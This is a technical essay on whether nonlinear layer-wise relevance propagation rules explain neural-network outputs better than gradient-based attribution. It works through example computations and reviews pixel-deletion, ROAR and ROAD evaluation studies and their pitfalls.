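# Do nonlinear relevance propagation rules keep more explanatory information than linear attribution?

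## Sensitivity, relevance, and what "linear" and "nonlinear" mean

Relevance propagation is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network, such as the score an image classifier computes for the class "cat". These methods pass that score backward through the network, layer by layer, until each input (each pixel, for an image) has a share of it. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the best-known version, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They contrasted it with sensitivity analysis, an older practice that scores each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. They wrote that such derivatives "are not useful for achieving our aim".

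Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), members of the same group, soon put the complaint in terms of information. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, they objected that a gradient contains no information on how salient a feature is in the given data point. They used "information" in its everyday sense, not for a measured quantity. Testing their claim first requires care with terms, because a propagation rule can be nonlinear in at least three unrelated ways.

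A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. Neuron $j$ takes the activations $x_i$ of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products together with a constant $b_j$ (the bias), and applies an activation function $g$ to the sum:

$$z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j).$$

The product $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the neuron's pre-activation. Two common choices of $g$ are the rectifier (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, and the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out toward −1 and 1. If $g$ returned its input unchanged, the whole network would reduce to one linear function plus a constant, which would be easy to explain.

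The gradient of the output $f(x)$ is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes them all in one backward pass.

In this literature, an explanation is a feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that sorts current methods by their mathematical assumptions, defines this as a vector with one signed contribution per input. This notion of explanation is narrow because it leaves out the steps between input and output, and it requires some way to split the credit for any joint effect of two inputs between them.

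### Two questions about a linear model

The difference between sensitivity and relevance already shows in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, set the two side by side. Sensitivity analysis returns $|w_i|$ or $w_i^2$, depending on the variant. The natural relevance score is the term that input $i$ adds to the sum, $w_i x_i$. Here is a model with four inputs and output 2:

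| Input | Value | Weight | Absolute weight | Squared weight | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 9 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |

Sensitivity analysis ranks input 4 first, although input 4 is zero and adds nothing to this output. It ranks input 1, which adds the most, last. The relevance scores sum to the output, 2. The squared sensitivities sum to 39, which is the squared length of the gradient and has no particular connection with the output.

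Samek and colleagues illustrate the same thing with a photograph of a scooter. On their network, sensitivity analysis marks parts of the empty street, which they point out makes sense because painting motorbike-like structures there would raise the scooter score. LRP marks the scooter. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) puts the contrast as two questions, "what makes this image more/less a car?" for sensitivity and "what makes this image a car?" for relevance. Both questions are reasonable, and the first is useful to someone who wants to know how to change the output.

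Bach and colleagues gave a geometric version of the argument. They treat $f(x) = 0$ as the point of greatest uncertainty between yes and no, and ask what separates the input from that boundary. The gradient at $x$ points uphill, toward some nearby optimum, and this direction need not resemble the one from the boundary to $x$. This seems right, but it is only an argument against using raw derivatives to measure importance, and it doesn't favor any particular way of propagating relevance.

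Input 4 gets zero relevance because its value is zero, which makes sense if zero means that the feature is absent. But for pixels, zero may just be the code for black. Sarpong and Commey discuss a different method that uses an all-zero reference, and warn that black pixels are themselves features to an image model. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a common form of LRP implicitly uses the same reference. In a linear model, shifting every pixel value so that black becomes −0.5, and adjusting the bias to compensate, changes the relevance of every pixel with a nonzero weight but doesn't change the sensitivities.

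Multiplying the derivative by the input also gives the score $w_i x_i$. This product, gradient times input, is the standard linear attribution for networks of any kind. It is a harder baseline for LRP to beat than sensitivity analysis, because on a linear model it equals the obvious relevance score. In deep rectifier networks, the simplest LRP rule still reproduces it.

### Conservation

In a deep network the output is no longer a plain sum over inputs, so Bach and colleagues share it out one layer at a time. They set the relevance of the output neuron to $f(x)$. Each neuron $j$ then sends a message $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ to every neuron $i$ that feeds it, and the relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of the messages that arrive:

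$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

The equation on the left is the conservation requirement. If it holds at every neuron, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and the input scores sum to $f(x)$. Montavon, Samek and Müller compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current that enters a node must also leave it. Sarpong and Commey list layer-wise conservation among the field's axioms and note that it implies completeness, which means that the scores add up to the quantity being explained.

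Conservation is a weak requirement, as its inventors acknowledged. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms satisfy, and they give an example of a bad one, which shares the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the linear model above, that scheme would assign the inputs 1, 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The total is right, but input 3, which lowered the output by 3, now appears to support it. Montavon, Bach and colleagues mention two cruder schemes that also conserve relevance, one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and one that gives it all to the first pixel. A correct total is therefore little evidence that a heatmap explains the output well, since that depends almost entirely on the rule for computing the messages.

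### The rules, on one neuron

A neuron with no bias and incoming contributions of +4, +1 and −3 has a pre-activation of 2. Suppose it also receives a relevance of 2 from the layers above.

The basic rule, also known as LRP-0 or the z-rule, shares relevance in proportion to signed contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

The three inputs receive 4, 1 and −3. With a bias, the total is multiplied by $1 - b_j/z_j$, because the bias also takes a share (or adds relevance, if it is negative and the pre-activation is positive). A small denominator is a worse problem. If the last contribution changes from −3 to −4.9 and the neuron's relevance stays at 2, the pre-activation falls to 0.1 and the shares become 80, 20 and −98, which still sum to 2.

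The epsilon rule adds a constant $\epsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j.$$

With $\epsilon = 2$ the original neuron passes on 2, 0.5 and −1.5, and the stabilizer absorbs half of the total. The stabilizer shrinks all the shares within a neuron by the same factor, but neurons whose contributions nearly cancel lose most of their relevance, while those with large pre-activations keep theirs. The size of $\epsilon$ therefore matters, and it varies a lot in practice. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses $10^{-6}$, while *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses 0.1 at every layer and reports a smoother redistribution. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes $\epsilon$ as a somewhat arbitrary constant that may add noise or dampen the explanation.

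The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions in separate pools. Write $z_{ij}^+$ for a contribution if it is positive (and zero otherwise) and $z_{ij}^-$ for a contribution if it is negative. In the form that Samek and colleagues use,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_h z_{hj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_h z_{hj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \quad \beta \ge 0.$$

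With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the positive pool is twice the neuron's relevance, or 4, and is split four to one into shares of 3.2 and 0.8. The negative pool is −2, all of which goes to the single negative input.

The positive-only rule is the special case $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, which drops the negative pool. It is also called the z-plus rule, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that it coincides with Excitation Backprop, which another group developed. The rule gives 1.6, 0.4 and 0 on the example.

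The gamma rule is a compromise. It keeps negative contributions but gives positive weights a bonus of size $\gamma$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_h x_h (w_{hj} + \gamma w_{hj}^+)} R_j,$$

where $w_{ij}^+$ is $\max(0, w_{ij})$. When the activations $x_i$ are non-negative, as they are after a rectifier, $\gamma = 0$ gives the basic rule back and a very large $\gamma$ approaches the positive-only rule. With $\gamma = 1$ the contributions count as 8, 2 and −3.

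| Rule | Input with +4 | Input with +1 | Input with −3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2 | 2 |
| Positive-only | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.29 | 0.57 | −0.86 | 2 |

Every row keeps the four-to-one ratio between the two positive inputs. On a single neuron like this one, the rules differ only in the overall scale and in how much weight the negative side gets. The basic rule is equivalent to an alpha-beta rule whose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary from neuron to neuron. Here they are 2.5 and 1.5, and for the neuron with contributions +4, +1 and −4.9 they are 50 and 49. Fixing them at 2 and 1 prevents the explosion, but both neurons then pass down the same shares, 3.2, 0.8 and −2, so the result no longer shows how close the contributions came to cancelling in the forward pass.

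The sign convention for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ varies between papers. Bach and colleagues (2015) add the two pools and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, while Samek and colleagues (2016) subtract the negative pool and require $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in the 2016 formula is therefore the same as setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ in the 2015 formula. Putting 2 and 1 into the 2015 formula gives shares of 3.2, 0.8 and +2, which triples the total and makes the negative input's share positive. Bach and colleagues' illustration, which sets both to one half, also gives that input a share of +1, as much as the other two together. Both conventions are still in use. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) requires $\alpha - \beta = 1$, and *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*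 (2026) requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$.

The same optimal-transport paper points out a problem that neither convention solves. The alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only if every neuron has contributions of both signs, an assumption that, according to the paper, the literature leaves implicit. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a neuron with relevance 5 and contributions +4 and +1 passes down 8 and 2, twice what it received, because it has no negative contributions to offset the doubled positive ones. The paper's remedy is to set the weights separately for each neuron, which amounts to using the positive-only rule wherever negative contributions are missing.

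These rules all began as plausible heuristics. Montavon, Bach and colleagues later supplied a derivation called deep Taylor decomposition. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations below it and approximates that function to first order around a nearby root point, a set of activations at which the relevance would be zero. If the activations are non-negative and the root search reduces only the inputs with positive weights, the first-order terms are exactly the positive-only shares. Other domains and root points yield other rules.

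### Three senses of "nonlinear"

"Linear attribution" has a fairly clear meaning. The gradient describes the flat surface tangent to $f$ at the input $x$, and gradient times input gives the terms of that linear function. "Nonlinear propagation" is less clear, because the backward pass is linear in the relevance it carries. With the activations fixed, doubling $R_j$ doubles every share. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) therefore describes each rule by a matrix per layer. The entries of those matrices can depend nonlinearly on the activations, and in that dependence a rule can depart from the gradient (a) at the activation function, (b) in its treatment of signs, or (c) where the network multiplies or normalizes its own activations.

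At the activation function, the gradient uses the slope $g'(z_j)$. To see what the basic rule uses, write the neuron's relevance as its activation times some factor, $R_j = x_j c_j$, and substitute:

$$R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} \, \frac{g(z_j)}{z_j} \, c_j.$$

This has the form of the chain rule, but with the ratio of output to input, $g(z_j)/z_j$, in place of the slope. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) states the result as a proposition about the epsilon rule. For a hyperbolic tangent at $z_j = 2$, the slope is about 0.07 and the ratio about 0.48, so a neuron that passes back very little gradient still passes back a good deal of relevance. For a rectifier, the ratio equals the slope, so this kind of nonlinearity disappears.

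Bach and colleagues also pointed out that once a neuron's relevance is fixed, the activation function does not affect how that relevance is shared, because the basic rule needs only the contributions and their sum. The function still has an influence through the neuron's activation, which helps determine how much relevance arrives from above. The rules therefore do not need a differentiable network. Bach and colleagues applied the method to a classifier with discontinuous feature weights and judged the explanations reasonable from the look of the heatmaps. Not needing a gradient widens the range of models the method can handle, but it is not evidence that the scores are better where a gradient exists.

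Treating positive and negative contributions differently has nothing to do with activation functions. If the example neuron were purely linear, with output 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, each input's contribution would be clear, but the positive-only rule would still return 1.6, 0.4 and 0. The alpha-beta and gamma rules also depart from the plain sum. These rules reflect a decision about how much counter-evidence an explanation should show. Montavon, Bach and colleagues acknowledge that requiring all relevance to be non-negative means assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence.

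Practical advice on this choice has been empirical. Montavon, Samek and Müller recommend using the deep Taylor rules by default, and switching from the positive-only rule to $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in the hidden layers if the heatmaps look too diffuse or the user needs negative relevance. They report that $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet, an image classifier, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. If neither works well, they suggest trying more rules and keeping whichever does best on a test that removes the highest-scoring inputs first. A rule chosen this way has an unfair advantage in any later comparison that uses the same images and test.

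Products raise a different difficulty. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Gradient times input gives each factor a score of 1, so the total is 2 and conservation fails. Conservation can be restored by treating $x_1$ as a constant weight, which gives $x_2$ the full 1 and $x_1$ nothing, or by giving each factor half. Sarpong and Commey obtain both answers from Integrated Gradients by changing the reference point. Starting from $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ gives (0, 1), and starting from zero for both gives (1/2, 1/2). They regard both as valid relative to their reference points, which suggests that the choice depends at least as much on what one wants to compare the input with as on accuracy.

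Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many such products. A transformer computes attention weights, which determine how much each position in a text draws on every other position, and multiplies them by values from those positions. The attention weights come from products of "query" and "key" vectors, followed by the softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. Layer normalization rescales activations by statistics that also depend on the input. *Playing the network backward* describes two ways to handle these operations. Some rules hold the attention weights and normalization statistics constant and send relevance only through the values. AttnLRP, a method from 2024, also propagates relevance through the softmax and the query-key product.

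A rule can depart from the gradient in any combination of these three ways. For example, a positive-only rule that holds attention constant treats signs nonlinearly but products linearly. On a plain rectifier network with no products or normalization, the basic rule doesn't depart from the gradient in any of the three ways, even though it is called relevance propagation and uses that method's backward pass.

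## Removing image regions and words: relevance against sensitivity

A simple way to check a pixel ranking is to destroy the top-ranked pixels and record how far the class score falls. Bach and colleagues did this in 2015 by flipping single pixels in binary images. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the procedure to color photographs and used it to compare LRP with sensitivity analysis. In its first years, the claim that relevance propagation does better than sensitivity analysis rested largely on this experiment.

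### The 2015 experiment

The test uses a heatmap only as a ranking. The heatmap puts the regions of an image in an order $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$, most relevant first, and a function $g$ destroys them one at a time:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g(x^{(k-1)}, r_k).$$

After each step the network computes its score again. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the drops,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

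where the angle brackets stand for the mean over all images. If the important regions come early in the ranking, the score falls early and the AOPC is large.

In the four-input linear model from the previous section, the inputs contribute 4, 1, −3 and 0 to the output of 2. Suppose we remove an input by setting it to zero. Removing the inputs in order of relevance (1, 2, 4, 3) changes the output from 2 to −2, −3, −3 and 0, which gives an AOPC of 3.2. Removing them in order of sensitivity (4, 3, 2, 1) changes it from 2 to 2, 5, 4 and 0, which gives an AOPC of −0.6. A random order scores 1 on average, so sensitivity analysis can do worse than chance on this test even when the model is linear and the derivatives are exact.

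Samek and colleagues took 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which contains ImageNet photographs of objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain scenes. The Caffe reference model classified the ImageNet photographs, and another network, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. Each region was a square of 9×9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image, and $g$ replaced every pixel in it with a random value from a uniform distribution. They chose random values so that a region would count as highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They replaced 100 regions per image (15.7% of its area) and repeated the process 10 times to reduce the effect of chance.

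For sensitivity analysis, they scored each pixel by the Euclidean norm of its three color derivatives or by their largest absolute value. For LRP, they used the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 100$. They took these settings from Bach and colleagues without tuning them. The comparison also included a random order and deconvolution, an older method that runs the network's filters backward and discards negative signals at each rectifier.

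LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution came second and sensitivity analysis last. Sensitivity analysis did worse than the random order on SUN397 but clearly better on MIT Places, at least in the early steps, although the same network classified both. The ranking of the methods stayed the same with dropout left on, which randomly disables some of the networks' neurons.

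The gaps were much larger on ILSVRC2012 than on the scenes. Samek and colleagues attribute this to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere, so that removing a random patch lowers the classifier's score nearly as much as removing a well-chosen one. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the AOPC rose and fell with the network's accuracy during training. The AOPC therefore depends on both the heatmap and the classifier, and comparing methods makes sense only on the same network.

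They also measured how well the heatmaps compress, since they believed that a good heatmap should be sparse and free of noise. These are the average file sizes in kilobytes, as PNG and then as JPEG:

| Images | Sensitivity | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 183 / 25 | 166 / 20 | 154 / 14 |
| ILSVRC2012 | 177 / 22 | 164 / 18 | 154 / 13 |
| MIT Places | 183 / 25 | 167 / 20 | 155 / 14 |

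The differences are consistent, but they are weak evidence about explanation, because a completely blank heatmap would compress better than any of these.

### Why sensitivity came last

Samek and colleagues traced the result to two properties of their sensitivity maps. Backpropagation through a rectifier multiplies the signal by one if the neuron is active and by zero if it isn't. This on/off factor makes the backward pass discontinuous, and they expected it to produce heatmaps of mostly local features, such as those that would make this particular car look more like a car. They also pointed out that taking a norm discards the sign of the derivative.

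The argument about the sign is stronger than the argument about the switch. LRP has the same on/off factor on these networks, because an inactive rectifier receives no relevance under either rule in the experiment. The missing sign directly affects the test, because destroying evidence against a class raises that class's score. Input 3 causes most of the trouble in the linear example. Sensitivity analysis ranks it second, but removing it raises the output from 2 to 5.

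They explained the SUN397 result differently. The network was trained on MIT Places, so SUN397 photographs lie outside its training data, where training has not properly shaped the function and its derivatives mean little. This is plausible, but they offered it after the fact to explain a single contrast. It also raises a problem for the test, because a photograph with a hundred patches of colored noise is surely further from the training data than an ordinary SUN397 photograph.

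Samek and colleagues conceded that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem". The test measures which regions matter when one changes them in any way, not just in the direction of the gradient. They saw no conflict with earlier work in which tiny, coordinated changes to an image flip its classification, because those changes move the whole image in a chosen direction.

They insisted, however, that the test gives LRP no artificial advantage, since it makes no use of conservation. That is correct about conservation, but there is another connection between the two. In a linear model, setting input $i$ to zero lowers the output by exactly $w_i x_i$, which is its relevance. Ranking by relevance is then the best possible order by construction. If the replacement is random with mean $m$, the expected drop is $w_i (x_i - m)$, which is nearly the same thing when pixel values center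 on $m$. So in the linear case the test measures the quantity that LRP computes, and it would be surprising if sensitivity analysis had won. (Gradient times input would give the same ranking there, and the experiment did not include it.)

In their 2016 summary of LRP, Samek and colleagues reproduced only the ILSVRC2012 comparison and described the LRP explanations as quantitatively better. They did not include the contrast between SUN397 and MIT Places.

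### Deleting words

The same design works for text, where it needs no noise patches. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) trained a small convolutional network to sort forum posts from the 20Newsgroups collection into twenty topics. Each word enters the network as a vector of 300 numbers. The network has 800 filters that each span two consecutive words, followed by a rectifier, a maximum over the whole text and a linear layer. It classified 80.19% of the test documents correctly.

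They deleted a word by setting its vector to zero. For LRP, they used the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and summed the relevance over each word's 300 components. For sensitivity analysis, they scored each word by the squared length of its gradient. They kept only documents of at least 100 words, of which the network had classified 4,154 correctly and 809 wrongly, and deleted up to 50 words from each. In both groups, they computed the scores for the document's true topic, whatever the network had predicted.

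Deleting the highest-scoring words first from correctly classified documents reduced accuracy fastest with LRP. Accuracy fell more slowly with sensitivity analysis, but still clearly faster than with random deletion, so sensitivity analysis did find relevant words. In misclassified documents, deleting the lowest-scoring words first raised accuracy with LRP, because words with negative relevance count against the true topic and removing them helps the network classify the document correctly. The words with the lowest sensitivity had less influence than randomly chosen ones.

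A low sensitivity score means that small changes to a word's input barely affect the classifier's output. The squared gradient cannot mark a word as opposing a topic, so the experiment on misclassified documents mostly confirms that sensitivity scores have no sign. Arras and colleagues likewise attribute part of the result to LRP's signed scores. In their example, a post about space sickness mentions a roller coaster ride. LRP gives "ride" strongly negative relevance for every displayed topic except motorcycles, while sensitivity analysis gives it a mildly positive score even for motorcycles.

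They also summed each document's word vectors, weighted by the scores, and projected the sums onto two dimensions. With one weight per word, LRP and standard sensitivity analysis separated the topics about equally well. With a separate weight for each of a word vector's 300 components, LRP produced the clearest clusters. Since they computed the weights for the predicted topic, some of this separation may come from the prediction itself rather than the words.

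Zeroing word vectors can again make the test favor methods that resemble it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a current version of the test for language models, which removes tokens (words or pieces of words) in steps of 5%. The paper notes that if the test scores the change in predicted probability, no method should in theory beat Value Zeroing, which directly measures the effect of zeroing features. It therefore counts how often the predicted class changes instead, which reduces this built-in advantage but doesn't quite remove it.

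### Retraining after removal

A more basic objection to the image experiments is that the score may fall because the damaged image is unusual, not because it has lost anything important. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) acknowledges that such images may lie outside the training distribution and mislead comparisons between methods. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the most fatal flaws of the procedure.

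Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean color, which reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information a network needs to recognize the class was still in the images, but the original network had not been trained on inputs of this kind.

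They therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). An attribution method ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets. The researchers replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the mean color and train new networks from scratch on the modified images. If the method has found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly. They first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which 4 were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

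On ImageNet and two other large image collections, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the input, and guided backpropagation is a gradient that discards negative signals at rectifiers. With 90% of the pixels removed, the best and worst of the three methods differed by only about 4 to 5 percentage points of accuracy. All three had seemed to work well when the researchers skipped the retraining.

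This poor result for sensitivity analysis depends on the variant tested. The gradient that did worse than random was signed, whereas Samek and colleagues used norms, which have no sign. When Hooker and colleagues squared their scores, all three methods became slightly better than random. The large gains came from averaging 15 squared maps made with noisy copies of the image, or from taking the variance of such maps. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, so their benchmark casts doubt on the procedure behind the 2015 ranking but does not reverse the ranking.

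The 0.5% figure also overstates the problem for the 2015 experiment, because Samek and colleagues destroyed at most 15.7% of each image and compared every method with a random order, which also creates strange-looking patches. That comparison removes the average effect of a patch but not effects that depend on where the patches land. For instance, noise on a plain wall might disturb the network more than noise on foliage.

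Hooker and colleagues admitted that the retrained networks are not the network whose decisions the heatmap explains, and that accuracy may not drop if other pixels carry the same information as the missing ones. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. This is a serious limitation here because the claim about relevance propagation concerns what a particular network did with a particular input. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also objects that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue.

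### What the missing pixels give away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the blanked-out region itself tells a retrained network. For example, if the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good heatmap marks the object. After the object is blanked out, a retrained network can still answer perfectly by checking which side is blank. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the heatmap scores very badly even though it marked the right region.

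Their analysis uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one learns about one variable by observing another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the image after removal and filling. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the surviving pixel values, which is the only term the test is meant to measure. The second term is what the shape of the mask reveals about the class. The third term can cancel the second, but it vanishes if one can recover the mask from the filled image. This recovery is easy when the filling is a single fixed color, so nothing then offsets the second term.

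On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the masks alone, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network given full images. The proposed fix fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors (1/6 for each direct neighbor and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to detect.

They then ranked eight attribution methods under several versions of the test and computed the rank correlation between the versions. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

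| Versions compared | Fixed color | Neighbor average |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When a fixed color replaces the removed pixels, the methods' ranking in one version of the test is practically useless for predicting their ranking in another. One variant of Integrated Gradients was the worst of its family when the most relevant pixels were removed first and the best when the least relevant were removed first. With the better filling, the rankings mostly agree, and retraining hardly changes them. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend skipping retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%, and call this version remove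 and debias (ROAD).

This partly justifies returning to the older practice of testing the original network directly, provided the removed regions are filled in well. The random noise used in 2015 is presumably about as conspicuous as a fixed color. The eight methods were all variants of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, so this study doesn't rank LRP either.

### LRP under different fillings

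Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) open *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* with a small comparison of LRP, Integrated Gradients (IG) and saliency, the usual name for a gradient map. They filled the missing regions either with content from random training images or with the output of a diffusion model, which generates a plausible replacement image.

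| Filling | Removed first | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Most influential | IG | LRP | Saliency |
| Training images | Least influential | LRP | Saliency | IG |
| Diffusion model | Most influential | LRP | Saliency | IG |
| Diffusion model | Least influential | IG | LRP | Saliency |

Blücher and colleagues present this as a problem, since a researcher could pick the setup that suits a favored method. Integrated Gradients comes first in two rows of the table and last in the other two, so LRP has no stable advantage over it. But LRP ranks above saliency in all four rows. This supports the 2015 ranking better than the 2015 experiment does, because none of these fillings is colored noise.

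They also judge a filling before applying any attribution method, by removing random regions and recording how much of the original class's predicted probability remains. A slow decline means that the filling disturbs the network little. The choice of filling affected this score most, with an interquartile range of 0.188 across the options, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. But two ResNet-50 networks with different training reacted very differently to mean-colored patches, and the one with more elaborate training still confidently predicted the correct class in heavily damaged images. Whether a patch counts as strange therefore depends on how the network was trained, so results from the classifiers of 2015 are hard to transfer to current ones.

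Blücher and colleagues combine the two removal orders into one measure, symmetric relevance gain, to get a single ranking per comparison. It is essentially the area between the two curves, which is large when the score falls fast if the most influential regions are removed first and slowly if the least influential are. A filling that damages every image lowers both curves, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that effect. Blücher and colleagues report that the measure gives consistent rankings across 40 combinations of filling, segmentation and network.

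*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by Samek, Montavon and others that includes developers of LRP among its writers, also changed how removed regions are filled. It uses simple inpainting, which reconstructs a missing region from its surroundings. In its test on two image classifiers, Integrated Gradients had by far the fastest initial drop and then stagnated. The review associates that early drop with adversarial examples (small changes that fool a network without removing anything a person would call evidence) and notes that LRP and occlusion avoid this problem. This may well be right. If so, a steep early drop, which counted in favor of LRP in 2015, is no longer enough to call an explanation good.

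### A better score with less information

These repairs all assume that the best-scoring heatmap is the most informative one. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) show that this can be false. They define "information", which the debate about LRP had left undefined, as the mutual information between the heatmap and the model-side facts (the trained network and the attribution method), with the input image held fixed. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Blurring a heatmap without using the network therefore can't increase the information it contains about the network.

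Yet blurring the maps improved their scores in most of the 81 comparisons, which covered nine maps, three image collections and three levels of removal. Under ROAR, a Gaussian blur improved the mean score in 76 comparisons, and a filter that spreads local maxima improved it in 74. Under ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. Smoothness alone also predicted most of the differences in score between the methods' unprocessed maps, with $R^2$ values between 0.82 and 0.95.

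The reason seems to be that deleting one compact region destroys more information than deleting scattered pixels. On a collection of bird photographs, deleting a random 50% of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same total area left it with 28%. Neither mask was based on any information about the network.

Song and colleagues did not test LRP either, but their result suggests that the difference in smoothness reflected in the 2015 file sizes may have helped LRP. Its heatmaps were smoother than sensitivity maps, and smoother maps do better on removal tests for reasons unrelated to what they reveal about the network. The 2015 design limits this advantage because every method had to remove whole 9×9 squares. However, a method could still choose adjacent squares, and the published curves don't show how much of LRP's lead came from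 that.

### Recent tests

Newer studies still use the perturbation test, but more carefully. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies it to heatmaps that are mathematically guaranteed to be stable under small changes to the image. On a ResNet-18, LRP and RISE, a method based on random masks, caused the steepest drop in confidence after the first deletion. When the researchers computed the heatmaps at the network's final layer, most methods flipped the prediction immediately, including some that located the object poorly. They suspect that the coarse grid pattern of these heatmaps creates its own artifacts.

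In the tests in *Hidden Monotonicity*, scores also depended on the layer at which the researchers read the heatmap. Almost every method scored best at layer 14, and LRP with the gamma rule was not the strongest method at the first layer. If one method's heatmap is read at the pixels and another's at a hidden layer, the difference in their scores may therefore come from the layers.

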